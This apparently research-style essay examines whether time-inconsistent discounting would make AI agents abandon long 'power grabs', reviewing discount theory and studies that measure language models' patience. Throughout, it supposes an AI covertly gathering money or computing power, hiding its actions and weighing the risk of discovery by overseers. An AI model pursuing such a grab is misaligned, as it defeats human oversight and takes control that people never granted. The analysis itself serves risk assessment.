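# Time-inconsistent discounting and long power grabs by AI agents

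## Long plans, discounting and the reversal of preferences

Discounting means giving an outcome less weight the later it comes. Economists and computer scientists use it to model choice over time. Discounting is time-inconsistent when the relative weight of two future dates changes merely because time passes. Such an agent can settle on a plan on Monday and want to drop it on Tuesday, although it has learned nothing new and still has the same goals.

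A power grab, meaning a plan by which an AI gains control or resources that people have not granted it, could well be slow and demanding. The AI might have to gather money or computing power, hide what it was doing and risk discovery for months before it gained anything. A plan like this, which takes effort and carries risk throughout but brings its reward only after the last step, is an end-loaded plan. Could an agent that keeps re-weighing the future carry one through to the end?

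### Caring about the future and sticking to the plan

In the essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith lists conditions an AI must meet before it would seek power in the way that most worries people who study loss of control. Two separate conditions concern time. The first is an adequate time horizon, which means the AI must care about consequences far enough ahead that there is time both to get the power and to use it. If an AI has ten minutes to finish a coding task, extra computing power might help in principle, but ten minutes may be too short to hack into it. The second is adequate execution coherence, which means the AI's later behaviour must be consistent enough that it carries out the plan it chose and does not abandon or undermine it in favour of other priorities. Carlsmith notes that people often fail at this, as when someone resolves to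 go to the gym every day and then doesn't.

Time-inconsistency can undermine an agent's coherence even when its planning horizon is long enough. An agent may care enough about what happens in five years to begin a five-year plan, yet fail to finish it because nearer rewards gain weight relative to the plan's payoff as they approach.

Carlsmith thinks that existing AI agents already have execution coherence, at least in a weak form, and that developers are trying to give them more of it, since an assistant that can do a week-long coding project has to see the project through. He finds the time horizon harder to judge, partly because the length needed depends on how fast an AI could take and use power. This seems right, but an agent that reliably finishes its assigned work has shown only that it keeps going when nothing it prefers is available along the way, not that it would pass up a nearer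 reward it had come to want more.

Many things can break an agent's coherence, such as a lost file, a distraction or a bad estimate of the odds. Time-inconsistency is unusual because the agent need not make any mistake. Dropping Monday's plan is correct by the weights the agent gives to sooner and later rewards on Tuesday, and better reasoning on Tuesday only makes it more certain of that. A change of plan is not time-inconsistent if it is a response to new information. For example, a perfectly consistent AI would also give up a power grab if it found out that its overseers were watching.

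### Three discount functions

Let D be the delay, the number of steps between now and some outcome. A discount function assigns a weight to each D. The agent multiplies the value of every outcome by its weight, adds up the results for each available plan, and picks the plan with the largest total. The literature mostly uses three discount functions.

Exponential discounting multiplies value by the same factor for each period of delay, so the weight is

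δ^D, with δ between 0 and 1.

Computer scientists usually call exponential discounting "geometric discounting". Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, mention one interpretation of it, in which the agent has the same probability of dying at every step and cares about nothing after its death. On that interpretation, an AI that expected a 1 per cent chance of permanent shutdown at each step would have a discount factor, δ, of 0.99.

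Hyperbolic discounting divides value by a quantity that grows in proportion to the delay. The weight is

1/(1 + kD),

where a larger k makes for a steeper curve. The weight falls quickly at first and slowly later.

Quasi-hyperbolic discounting keeps the exponential form and adds a single extra penalty, β, on everything that is not immediate:

1 when D = 0, and βδ^D when D is 1 or more.

A β below 1 represents present bias. In *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997), the economist David Laibson used this form to study household saving. Economists like it because it captures this bias while keeping the mathematics almost as easy as with exponential discounting.

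| Delay in steps | Exponential, δ = 0.9 | Hyperbolic, k = 0.1 | Quasi-hyperbolic, β = 0.7, δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.909 | 0.693 |
| 10 | 0.349 | 0.500 | 0.633 |
| 50 | 0.005 | 0.167 | 0.424 |
| 100 | 0.00003 | 0.091 | 0.256 |

Whether an agent's preferences stay consistent over time depends on how much weight an outcome loses when it is delayed by one more step. Under the exponential function in the table, it always loses a tenth of its weight, whether it slips from today to tomorrow or from step 50 to step 51. Under the hyperbolic function, it loses about 9 per cent at the first step and less than 2 per cent at step 50. Under the quasi-hyperbolic function, it loses 31 per cent at the first step and 1 per cent at every later step. The last two agents are inconsistent because they discount a given stretch of waiting lightly while it is far off and heavily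 once it arrives.

### 16 on Tuesday or 30 on Wednesday

Miller and Yampolskiy (2019) argue in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* that a highly capable general AI might well discount inconsistently, and they give a small example. Their agent uses the simplest hyperbolic function, 1/(1 + D), where D is the delay in days. On Monday, the agent knows that on Tuesday it will choose between 16 that day and 30 on Wednesday.

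On Monday, Tuesday is one day away and has a weight of 1/2, so the 16 is worth 8. Wednesday is two days away and has a weight of 1/3, so the 30 is worth 10. The agent therefore prefers to wait for the 30.

On Tuesday the 16 is immediate and counts in full. The 30 is now one day away and has a weight of 1/2, so it is worth 15, and the agent takes the 16.

Economists call this a preference reversal. The agent prefers the larger, later reward from a distance, but the smaller, sooner one when it is close. Both rewards gained value overnight because both came nearer, but the smaller one's value doubled, from 8 to 16, while the larger one's rose by half, from 10 to 15. If time runs continuously, the two curves cross when the smaller reward is a seventh of a day away, or about three and a half hours. Until then, the agent plans to wait for the larger reward.

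An exponential discounter facing the same offer makes the same choice on both days, though which choice it makes depends on δ. With δ at 0.6, it prefers the 30 on Monday, by 10.8 to 9.6, and on Tuesday, by 18 to 16. With δ at 0.5, it prefers the 16 both times, by 8 to 7.5 and then by 16 to 15. Miller and Yampolskiy give the general reason. A day ahead, the agent prefers X tomorrow to Y the day after if δX > δ²Y. Dividing both sides by δ gives X > δY, which is the test the agent will apply the next day.

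Present bias produces the reversal too. With β at 0.5 and δ at 1, the agent halves the value of everything that is not immediate and otherwise doesn't discount. On Monday it compares 8 with 15 and intends to wait. On Tuesday it compares 16 with 15 and takes the smaller reward. The change comes only when one of the two options becomes immediate, but this can happen many times in an end-loaded plan, because every sacrifice is immediate at some point.

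Lattimore and Hutter cite a human example of preference reversal. Many people prefer 110 dollars in 31 days to 100 dollars in 30 days, but 30 days later they would rather have 100 dollars today than 110 dollars tomorrow.

### Which discount functions are consistent

In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955), the economist Robert Strotz concluded that when an agent weights outcomes by their distance from the present, only exponential discounting ensures that it never goes back on its plans. He called this the harmony case.

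Strotz worked in continuous time with the calculus of variations, but the idea is easier to follow in whole days. Let w(D) be the weight an agent gives to a reward at delay D. Seen from Monday, rewards on Tuesday and Wednesday have the weights w(1) and w(2). Seen from Tuesday, they have the weights w(0) and w(1). The agent will rank every pair of rewards on those two days the same way from Monday and from Tuesday only if the ratio of the weights stays the same, so w(2)/w(1) must equal w(1)/w(0). The same argument one day further out makes w(3)/w(2) equal w(2)/w(1), and it can be repeated for every later day. Each extra day therefore multiplies the weight by the same constant, δ. If w(0) is 1, the weights for delays of one, two and three days are δ, δ² and δ³, which is exponential discounting. An agent that does not discount is the limiting case in which δ is 1, and it is also consistent.

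The condition about distance from the present matters because an agent that weights fixed calendar dates can have weights of almost any shape without ever reversing its preferences. Strotz gives the example of drinking champagne on 26 September. He may give that pleasure a certain weight because the day is a certain number of weeks away, or because it is his birthday. The weight based on distance changes as the day approaches, but the weight based on the date does not.

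Lattimore and Hutter generalize this condition. They let the agent use any set of weights at each step of its life, and prove that it is time-consistent if and only if each later set weights the remaining dates in the same proportions as the first.

Multiplying every weight by the same positive number multiplies the value of every plan by that number, so the ranking of the plans stays the same. This proves one half of the claim. For the other half, suppose that the ratio between the weights for two dates changes. Then someone can construct a choice on which the agent will reverse itself. In the example, Monday's weights for Tuesday and Wednesday are 1/2 and 1/3, so on Monday the agent prefers to wait if the later reward is more than 1.5 times the earlier one. On Tuesday the weights are 1 and 1/2, so the later reward has to be more than twice the earlier one. Any pair of rewards whose ratio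 lies between 1.5 and 2 will produce a reversal, including the example's rewards of 16 and 30, whose ratio is 1.875.

The name of a discount function can be misleading about whether an agent meets the condition. A hyperbolic agent would meet it if it always counted delay from Monday. On Tuesday it would still weigh the two days at 1/2 and 1/3, compare 8 with 10, and wait. An agent that cares equally about everything up to a fixed final date, and about nothing afterwards, also meets it. But an agent that always looks a fixed number of steps ahead fails, because its horizon moves with it. If it counts only today and tomorrow, it favours the 16 on Monday, when the 30 is beyond its horizon, and the 30 on Tuesday, when it counts both. This reversal is towards the larger, later reward, so inconsistency does not always mean giving in to the nearer one. Lattimore and Hutter point out that game-playing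 programs that search to a fixed depth discount in this way, though this seems rarely to cause serious trouble in practice.

An agent that discounts exponentially can still reverse its preferences if δ changes over time. *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* studies agents whose discount factor varies from one step to the next, so that they in effect pursue a different objective each time they act. Suppose δ is 0.9 on Monday and 0.5 on Tuesday. On Monday the agent plans to wait for the 30, which it values at 24.3, over the 16, which it values at 14.4. On Tuesday it values the 30 at only 15, so it takes the 16.

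An agent that fails the condition may still carry out a power grab without reversing its preferences. Lattimore and Hutter define consistency as agreement in all environments, so an inconsistent agent may reverse in one environment and not in a great many others. Whether a particular power grab causes a reversal depends on what the agent could have instead along the way and on how the drawbacks are spread over time. The size of the inconsistency also matters. Lattimore and Hutter bound the loss that an agent suffers, by its original weights, when it re-plans at every step without noticing that its weights are changing. The bound is essentially a sum of the gaps between each step's weights and the next, so rounding errors in an exponential function are harmless. But the sum has a term for every step, and they construct a case in which the loss comes very close to the bound. A slight inconsistency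 that would hardly show in a ten-step task could therefore, in principle, add up to a large loss over thousands of steps.

### Would a rational agent be consistent anyway?

Under the usual definition of rationality, even a highly rational AI need not discount exponentially. Economists count an agent as rational if it can compare any two options, its preferences are not circular, and it picks the option it ranks highest. Miller and Yampolskiy observe that an agent can meet all these conditions on both Monday and Tuesday while ranking the options differently on the two days, much as two rational people can disagree. Paul Samuelson, who introduced the exponential model in 1937, stressed that its assumptions were arbitrary. Strotz saw nothing patently irrational in a person whose present preferences conflict with his later ones, provided that he takes the conflict into account when he plans.

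Miller and Yampolskiy give a better argument, based on markets. They show that an agent able to borrow and lend freely at a constant interest rate will discount sums of money exponentially, whatever its attitude to time. If the agent in the example could borrow at 1 per cent a day, it would choose the 30 on Tuesday, immediately borrow 29.70 against it, and have no reason to take the 16. The argument works for money because the agent can exchange a later sum for an earlier one. It doesn't extend to the weight the agent puts on later satisfaction itself, and Strotz warns against confusing the two. It also wouldn't obviously apply to a power grab, since an AI can hardly borrow against control it has yet to win.

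So an agent may or may not discount consistently. Both papers urge designers to choose consistent discounting when they can. Today's language models would have to be measured to find out whether they discount consistently.

### Impatience is a different thing

Whether an agent discounts consistently is independent of how much it cares about the long run, though the two are easy to confuse. Impatience means giving later outcomes less weight than earlier ones, and a consistent agent can be far more impatient than an inconsistent one.

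An exponential discounter with a factor of 0.9 per step gives an outcome 50 steps away a weight of 0.9^50, or about 0.005. A hyperbolic discounter with k = 0.1 gives it 1/(1 + 5), or about 0.17, more than thirty times as much. Over a single step the weights are nearly equal, at 0.90 and 0.91, so anyone who tested the two agents only on short delays would think they were equally patient.

Suppose both agents can give up 10 now to receive 1,000 after 50 steps. The exponential agent values that reward at about 5 and declines, while the hyperbolic agent values it at about 167 and starts. In Carlsmith's terms, the exponential agent is coherent but lacks the horizon for this plan. It would start a 43-step version, and discounting would never give it a reason to stop. The hyperbolic agent has a long enough horizon, but it may not want to continue at step 20 or step 40, when something else is within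 reach. Strotz reports a colleague's similar remark that an inconsistent spendthrift may behave more conservatively than someone who plans consistently but discounts the future more heavily.

If an AI model prefers a small reward now to a larger one later, that is evidence of impatience but not of inconsistency. To detect inconsistency, a tester has to offer the model the same two rewards, separated by the same interval, both in the near future and further away, and see whether its choice changes. The two traits also protect against long power grabs in different ways. A very impatient AI never begins one, while an inconsistent AI may begin one and do some damage before abandoning it.

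### Two kinds of planner

An inconsistent agent's behavior depends on whether it foresees its own preference reversals. A naive planner wrongly expects to keep weighing outcomes as it does now, while a sophisticated planner correctly predicts how it will weigh them later and plans around that.

Lattimore and Hutter formally define both the naive and the sophisticated agent. At every step, the naive agent finds the best plan under its current discount weights and takes the first action of that plan, as if it would carry out the rest. The sophisticated agent treats its later selves as other players in a game, each with its own weights, and chooses the best action given what they will do. This requires it to know exactly how its weights will change, which is a demanding requirement for any agent.

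Naive and sophisticated planners act differently even in the two-day example. Suppose that on Monday someone offers the agent 17 on Tuesday if it will give up the choice between 16 and 30. At Monday's weights, the 17 is worth 8.5. The naive planner expects to wait for the 30, which it values at 10, so it turns the offer down and ends up taking the 16 on Tuesday. The sophisticated planner knows it would take the 16, which is worth 8 on Monday, so it accepts the offer.

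## Whether AI agents discount inconsistently

A developer who writes an agent's discount function by hand can rule out all of these reversals by choosing an exponential function. But many of today's AI agents run on language models, whose discounting comes from training rather than a chosen formula. It could be inconsistent in several ways, some of them sensible in themselves.

### How inconsistency could arise

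The simplest way an AI agent could come to discount inconsistently is by imitating people. Dasgupta and Maskin note in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting* (2005) that people, pigeons and starlings all tend to become less patient as a reward comes closer. A language model first learns by predicting what people write, so it may pick up the same habit. Miller and Yampolskiy expect that an AI adopting some combination of human preferences could adopt their inconsistency too. An AI that tried to infer people's goals from their behaviour would have a related problem. Skalse and Abate prove in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2025) that if a person discounts non-exponentially, their behaviour generally doesn't contain enough information to identify the best policy.

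In what Skalse and Abate call bounded planning, an agent always looks a fixed number of steps ahead. Its horizon moves forward as it acts, which can also make its choices inconsistent, but this is unlikely to make it abandon a long plan. An agent that looks 20 steps ahead never begins a 50-step plan, because at the first step it sees only the drawbacks. It may begin a 15-step plan, but the plan's reward then stays in view at full weight, so a smaller reward that it has already considered can't make it switch. Only something that was out of view at the start could do that, such as a penalty ten steps after the plan's reward.

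Inconsistency might also grow out of a reasonable response to risk. A constant risk of losing an opportunity justifies exponential discounting, just as a constant risk of shutdown does. But often the agent won't know the rate of loss, which economists call the hazard rate. In 1998 Peter Sozou showed that it should then average the exponential curves for all the possible rates, and that the average can be exactly hyperbolic. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* gives the condition. Write λ for the hazard rate, so that a reward survives a delay D with probability e^(−λD). If the agent's uncertainty about λ follows an exponential distribution with mean k, the average over all rates is

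∫ (1/k) e^(−λ/k) e^(−λD) dλ = 1/(1 + kD).

The discount curve flattens at long delays because a reward is likely to survive that long only if the hazard rate is low, so the low rates largely determine the curve there.

Dasgupta and Maskin point out that an agent facing unknown risks won't reverse its preferences. If time passes and the reward is still there, the agent has learned that the hazard rate is probably lower than it expected, and it should become more patient. The earlier choice between 16 on Tuesday and 30 on Wednesday shows the effect. With k = 1, Sozou's agent values the two rewards on Monday at 8 and 10, just as the hyperbolic agent did. Suppose that the rewards can only vanish together, and that both are still on offer on Tuesday. The chance that they last one more day is now (1/3)/(1/2), or two-thirds, so the agent values the 30 at 20 and waits. It would reverse only if it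 kept using Monday's discount curve without updating it, for example because training had fixed that curve as a habit.

Dasgupta and Maskin trace reversals to a different uncertainty, about when a reward will arrive. Suppose an agent can pursue a reward of 10, due on day 5, or one of 12.5, due on day 10. Each has a risk of vanishing of about 10 per cent a day and an 8 per cent chance per day of arriving early. At the start, their formula values the two prospects at 6.8 and 7.2, so the agent pursues the larger reward. If neither has arrived after four days, the values are 9.1 and 8.7, and the agent switches to the smaller one. The chance of early arrival had added more to the larger reward's value, and much of that chance has now passed. This reversal isn't time-inconsistent, because the agent is responding to new information. It becomes time-inconsistent when the agent has the same tendency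 to switch even though the arrival dates are certain. An AI trained on tasks that often finish ahead of schedule could acquire such a tendency.

### Two consistent members, one inconsistent group

An agent can also become inconsistent by pooling the preferences of several exponential discounters. For example, it might give equal weight to two members, one with a δ of 0.9 and the other with a δ of 0.5, who are offered either 16 on Tuesday or 22 on Wednesday.

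| | 16, seen from Monday | 22, seen from Monday | 16, seen from Tuesday | 22, seen from Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient member, δ = 0.9 | 14.4 | 17.8 | 16 | 19.8 |
| Impatient member, δ = 0.5 | 8 | 5.5 | 16 | 11 |
| Average | 11.2 | 11.7 | 16 | 15.4 |

The patient member wants to wait on both days and the impatient member wants the 16 on both days, but the group's preference changes. On Monday the group prefers to wait, because the patient member would gain 3.4 by waiting and the impatient member would lose 2.5. By Tuesday the patient member's gain has grown by a ninth, to 3.8, and the impatient member's loss has doubled to 5, so the group prefers to take the 16.

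*Collective Dynamic Choice* (Jackson and Yariv, 2011) proves that whenever the members of a group have different discount rates, every method of combining their preferences must be time-inconsistent, unless it sometimes ignores a unanimous preference or makes one member a dictator. Adding up the members' utilities, as in the table, always produces a present bias. When Jackson and Yariv asked people in a laboratory to choose for such groups, three-quarters showed a present bias and fewer than 2 per cent were consistent. *Collective Time Preferences*, another version of the work, applies the result to a single decision maker with several "personalities". A language model trained on the writing and ratings of many people might fit that description.

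The theorem assumes that the group combines its members' preferences in the same way every day, so a group that doesn't do this can be consistent. If the group kept counting delays from Monday, then on Tuesday it would give the patient member a weight of 0.9 and the impatient member a weight of 0.5, and it would still choose to wait. But the impatient member would lose nearly all its influence over time. After ten days its weight would be about 0.001, compared with 0.35 for the patient member.

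### Would an unplanned utility function be inconsistent?

Miller and Yampolskiy go further and claim that if an AI's utility function emerges unpredictably from its code, it will "almost certainly" be time-inconsistent, because most ways of discounting the future are. Their premise is true, since exponential functions are a tiny minority of all the functions that fall with delay. But the conclusion follows only if the process that produces the utility function is about equally likely to produce any of these functions, and training is far more selective than that.

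In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, the standard objective has one fixed discount factor. Skalse and Abate write this objective as the sum of the agent's rewards, each multiplied by γ^t, where t is the step and γ corresponds to δ. An agent that learns to maximise this sum will behave like an exponential discounter, at least on tasks like those it trained on.

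Training can favour consistent behaviour even when the discount function is hyperbolic. In an example from Skalse and Abate, an agent can buy a gym membership for a reward of −1, exercise on the next step for −16, and receive 30 on the step after that. It discounts rewards by 1/(1 + D), where D is the delay in steps. At the start, the plan to exercise is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, while buying the membership and then going home is worth −1. Once the agent is at the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1 and going home is worth 0, so an agent that recalculates its preferences there will leave. But a training process that scores whole episodes from their first step gives 1 to an agent that exercises and −1 to one that leaves, so it reinforces exercising. To train an agent to leave, a developer would have to score each action with delays measured from the step at which it is taken.

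So "almost certainly" looks too strong for agents that learned by reinforcement. Inconsistent discounting is more plausible in whatever a model keeps from its earlier training to predict text, since that training didn't involve maximising a discounted sum and the text contained plenty of human impatience for the model to copy. Practice on hour-long tasks also gives an agent little reason to settle how it weighs next month against next year, so its consistency over short spans may not carry over to a plan that takes months. But an agent that started out inconsistent might later change its own preferences to remove the inconsistency, as Miller and Yampolskiy suggest, so theory alone doesn't settle how a given model discounts.

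### The shape of the curve

Researchers have mostly studied whether AI agents discount inconsistently by asking language models to choose between hypothetical sums of money. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) repeatedly offered models a choice between 1,000 dollars now and a sum from half to thirty times as large after 1 to 60 months. For each delay, they estimated the later sum that a model valued as much as 1,000 dollars now. The weight at that delay was 1,000 dollars divided by the later sum, so a later sum of 2,000 dollars gave a weight of 1/2. They then fitted an exponential and a hyperbolic function to the weights.

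For OpenAI's GPT-4o, the hyperbolic function fitted the data closely and the exponential one fitted poorly. Across models, the hyperbolic fit improved with scale while the exponential fit got worse, which suggests that more capable models may be further from consistent discounting. However, Mazeika and colleagues left out of the main analysis any model whose answers did not produce a consistent curve, so the trend covers only the models that had one. The trend also describes only the shape of the curve, and a model that fits a hyperbola perfectly can still discount so gently that the shape hardly matters.

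Erdem and Ashok (2025), in *Artificial Finance*, used the quasi-hyperbolic model instead. They asked seven models, 100 times each, what sum X in one year and what sum Y in ten years would be as attractive as 100 dollars now. If 100 = βδX and 100 = βδ¹⁰Y, then dividing one equation by the other gives

δ = (X/Y)^(1/9) and β = 100/(δX).

The median answers across the 53 countries and seven models in the data were 200 and 1,000 dollars, which give a δ of 0.84 and a β of 0.60, a strong present bias. The median answers for the models alone were much lower, at 105 and 259 dollars, which give a δ of 0.90 and a β of 1.05. A β above 1 is the opposite of present bias, and Erdem and Ashok report a β of 1.13 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. An agent with a β above 1 would reverse its preferences towards the larger, later reward, so it would tend to stay with a long plan.

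Erdem and Ashok also report a δ above 1 for four models, which would mean those models value a reward more the longer they have to wait for it. This is hard to reconcile with their data. By their formula, δ exceeds 1 only if a model requires less money for waiting ten years than for waiting one, but the median answers of the seven models ranged from 100 to 110 dollars for one year and from 150 to 310 dollars for ten. The finding of little or no present bias is better supported than the individual estimates.

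Some models' choices don't match any standard discount function, so it makes little sense to ask which one they use. One is Alibaba's small open model Qwen3-4B, tested in *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026), which varied the delay and the percentage by which the later reward was larger, then fitted a surface to the choices. The longer the delay, the smaller the increase needed for Qwen3-4B to choose the later reward, even when it reasoned before answering. The larger Qwen3-8B needed a bigger increase for longer delays, as one would expect, though it discounted short delays only weakly.

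### How steeply models discount

In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) gave several models the Kirby questionnaire, which psychologists use to estimate how steeply people discount. It has 27 choices between a smaller sum today and a larger one later. The scoring assumes a hyperbolic curve and estimates the discount parameter k, per day of delay, that best fits the answers, so the questionnaire measures steepness but does not test whether the curve is hyperbolic.

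Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Qwen3-8B all had a k of 0.0016, and Qwen3-4B had 0.0025. The human control group in the original research had 0.013, about eight times the value for Claude and Gemini. Rios-Sialer and colleagues also list a consistency score for each model, 93 per cent for Claude and Gemini. The score measures how well the answers fit together within the questionnaire, not consistency over time.

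The third row of this table comes from a finer test, described below.

| k per day | Weight after 50 days | After 1 year | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0016 (Claude and Gemini) | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.15 |
| 0.013 (human controls) | 0.61 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| 0.076 (Qwen3-4B, finer test) | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.004 |

A k of 0.0016 means very mild discounting. With 50 days to go, and ignoring the costs still to come, an agent with this k would drop a plan only for something worth more than 93 per cent of the final payoff. Its preferences would also reverse only in a narrow range of cases. Suppose it can have one reward on a certain day or a larger one 30 days later. A year ahead, it would wait if the later reward were at least 3.0 per cent larger, but on the day itself the later reward would have to be at least 4.8 per cent larger. Its preference reverses only if the difference is between those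 two figures. For the human controls, the same calculation gives a range of 6.8 to 39 per cent.

The finer test gave much less reassuring results. For each of the 27 questions, Rios-Sialer and colleagues varied the later sum, up to 20 times the immediate one, to find the exact point at which the model changed its answer. They ran this test only on the two Qwen3 models. For Qwen3-4B, the average k rose to 0.076, thirty times its score on the ordinary questionnaire, with values as high as 0.657 on individual questions. When the model wrote out its reasoning first, it had a switching point on only 10 of the 27 questions. It once chose 31 dollars today over 620 dollars in a week, giving inflation as a reason. A hyperbolic discounter would do that only with a k above 2.7.

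Rios-Sialer and colleagues conclude that these models lack a stable preference function. That seems right for Qwen3-4B, whose apparent patience depends on how closely it is tested. The figure for Claude and Gemini remains uncertain because it comes only from the ordinary questionnaire, which also made Qwen3-4B look patient.

### How easily the answers change

In a second experiment, Rios-Sialer and colleagues asked 30 models 960 questions each. Every question offered a choice between 20,000 dollars in six months and 100,000 to 500,000 dollars in ten years. Most also stated a time horizon by which the choice had to pay off. If that horizon was one, two or five years away, only the smaller sum could arrive in time, so the right answer did not depend on how patient the model was.

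A newer version of Qwen3-4B chose the sum that would arrive too late about half the time, because it mostly picked whichever option came first. When the researchers swapped the order, it chose the same sum in at most 6 per cent of cases. Several leading models, including the Claude family, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, were right 95 to 100 per cent of the time. The test shows that these models can take a stated deadline into account, which any agent with a long plan needs to do, but it doesn't measure discounting.

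The questions without a deadline are slightly better evidence about patience. Even there, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the ten-year sum 94 per cent of the time when it was listed second and 17 per cent when it was listed first, so its average is almost no evidence of how it weighs time. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 were steadier. Both always took the ten-year sum when it was 300,000 dollars or more. When it was 100,000 dollars, Opus took it 81 per cent of the time and GPT-5.4 took it 62.5 per cent. An agent with a k of 0.0016 would value that 100,000 dollars at about 14,600 dollars and the other option at about 15,500, so it would be nearly indifferent. At 300,000 dollars it would clearly prefer to wait. These two models' answers therefore fit reasonably well with the low k from the questionnaire.

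Instructions can also shift a model's patience. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) showed 12 models a list of eight choices between a sooner and a later payment of around 20 cents, and asked at which question they would first switch to the later one. The switching point implied a discount factor on a scale from 0.62 to 0.95. The researchers then told the models to be future-oriented or present-oriented. Only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini, which both reason before they answer, moved most of the way along the scale. GPT-4o tended to move in the wrong direction. Grok-3 gave the same answer regardless of the instruction, and Llama 3.1 8B gave answers scattered across the scale. For models like these, a single discount factor would be an average over noise or a default that has little to do with time.

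Researchers can also change a model's patience through steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's internal activations while it runs. Rios-Sialer and colleagues steered the newer Qwen3-4B and raised its odds of favouring a long-term answer over a short-term one by a factor of about 3.4. Stronger steering reduced the quality of its text.

Mráz and Shenk (2026), in *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, obtained larger effects with the bigger Qwen3-32B. They asked the model whether to take one sum now or another after a delay of one hour to ten years. Without steering, the later sum had to be 2.67 times the immediate one, averaged across delays, before the model recommended waiting. Strong steering towards the short term raised this ratio to 8.34, and strong steering towards the long term lowered it to 1.12. Random vectors of the same size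 had smaller effects, with no consistent direction.

Most of the change came at the longest delays. When the wait was ten years, the model steered towards the short term always took the money now. A developer might therefore be able to make a model less interested in distant payoffs. This would make the model more impatient, but its effect on the model's likelihood of abandoning a plan it had begun would depend on whether and how the shape of the discount curve changed.

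### From a curve to a reversal

None of these numbers comes from observing an agent reverse a choice. Dasgupta and Maskin explain that economists use "hyperbolic discounting" in two senses. It can mean that an agent is more patient in a choice between two distant rewards than in a separate choice between two near ones. It can also mean that an agent changes its mind about the same choice as time passes, and only this second kind of agent would abandon its own plan.

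The money studies don't even fully test the first sense, because none of them offers a model the same pair of rewards both soon and far in the future. Mazeika and colleagues, Mráz and Shenk, and the Kirby questionnaire all make the sooner reward immediate and vary only the delay to the later one. Tak and colleagues fit their surface to the time between the two rewards and the size of the premium, with no term for the delay before the sooner one.

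Even a test that asks about both versions of the choice could mislead. On Monday, Sozou's agent will take 16 today over 30 tomorrow, but prefer 30 in two days to 16 tomorrow. An agent that will reverse its preference and take the 16 on Tuesday gives the same answers. But if both rewards are still there on Tuesday, Sozou's agent waits for the 30. To tell the two agents apart, a tester has to ask again on Tuesday or make it clear from the start that neither reward can vanish.

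The curves may deserve more weight than this suggests, because a language model with fixed weights will answer the same question in much the same way whenever someone asks it in a fresh conversation, whereas human tastes and circumstances change from month to month. If the model really applies a hyperbolic curve to rewards it treats as certain, and always counts the delay from the moment of the question, it must reverse some of its preferences as the rewards get closer. The argument is weaker for an agent in the middle of a long task, because its plan and the record of its work are in its context and could change how it answers.

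It is even less clear what the answers reveal about the model's own preferences. A model can't spend the money, and an answer that equates 100 dollars now with 105 dollars in a year may reflect a market interest rate instead of an attitude to time. Mráz and Shenk's question comes from a user who wants advice, so the answer shows what the model recommends to someone else. Some answers also clearly echo human writing. Rios-Sialer and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B to answer as a heroin user, a group that discounts steeply in the human data. When it reasoned first, it chose to wait on 22 of the 27 questions and wrote about self-control and recovery. In one case it chose 54 dollars in 117 days over 54 dollars immediately.

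An echo could still matter, since an agent that has learned to talk like an impatient person may also act like one. To show that it does, an experiment would have to make the agent give up something real in its task, such as steps or computing resources, and let it change its mind along the way. One experiment with a 20-step wait, described later, partly meets these conditions. The most recent proprietary models in the money studies are Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, and none of these studies covers the strongest models of late 2026. If Mazeika and colleagues' trend with scale has continued, those models' choices would fit a hyperbola better than GPT-4o's did, but we can't infer from the trend how large their k would be.

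## The planner who does not foresee its own reversals

A naive planner may begin an end-loaded plan fully expecting to finish. Whether it finishes depends on how burdensome each step is when the agent reaches it, and on what else the agent could have then.

### Plans as paths through a graph

*Time-Inconsistent Planning* (Kleinberg and Oren, 2014) models a long project as a task graph, a network in which each node is a stage of progress and each arrow is an action with a cost. No arrow leads back to an earlier stage. The agent starts at one node and tries to reach a target node. It compares all the routes to the target, counting the next action at full cost and multiplying all later costs by β. It takes the first action on the route with the lowest total, then repeats the calculation from the new node. Kleinberg and Oren set δ to 1, so present bias is the only discounting.

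In their first example, β is 1/2 and there are three routes, labelled A, B and C here. Routes B and C start with the same action.

| Route | Costs in order | True total | Seen from the start | Seen after the shared action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16, 2, 2 | 20 | 18 | – |
| B | 8, 8, 8 | 24 | 16 | 12 |
| C | 8, 2, 16 | 26 | 17 | 10 |

The agent sets out on route B. After one action it switches to route C, where the next step has a small cost and the large cost comes one step later. Its total cost is 26, the highest of any route, when it could have been 20.

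*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives a formula for the naive planner's mistake in a hyperbolic agent. The naive agent predicts its choice d steps ahead by measuring every delay from today, so an outcome that will be immediate at that step gets a weight of only 1/(1 + kd). When the agent reaches that step, it measures delays from there instead and may choose differently.

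Kleinberg and Oren also study a version in which the agent can quit before reaching the target. They place a reward R at the target, and the agent multiplies this by β at every earlier node, even when the reward is only one action away. It quits if the lowest perceived cost of any remaining route is greater than βR.

In their example, an agent must take two actions, costing 1 and then 4, to get a reward of 7, and β is 1/2. At the start, the agent perceives a total cost of 1 + 2 = 3 and a reward of 3.5, so it takes the first action. The remaining cost is then immediate and counts as 4, while the reward still counts as 3.5, so the agent quits, having incurred a cost of 1 without getting the reward. A consistent agent with the same δ would have taken both actions, at a total cost of 5, and collected the 7.

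Belova, Dementiev and colleagues (2026) still use the model, with the same quitting rule, in *Structural Approach to Guiding a Present-Biased Agent*, and suggest that it could describe autonomous software agents as well as people. In a power grab, the cost of a step would include the effort and resources it takes, plus the expected loss from discovery.

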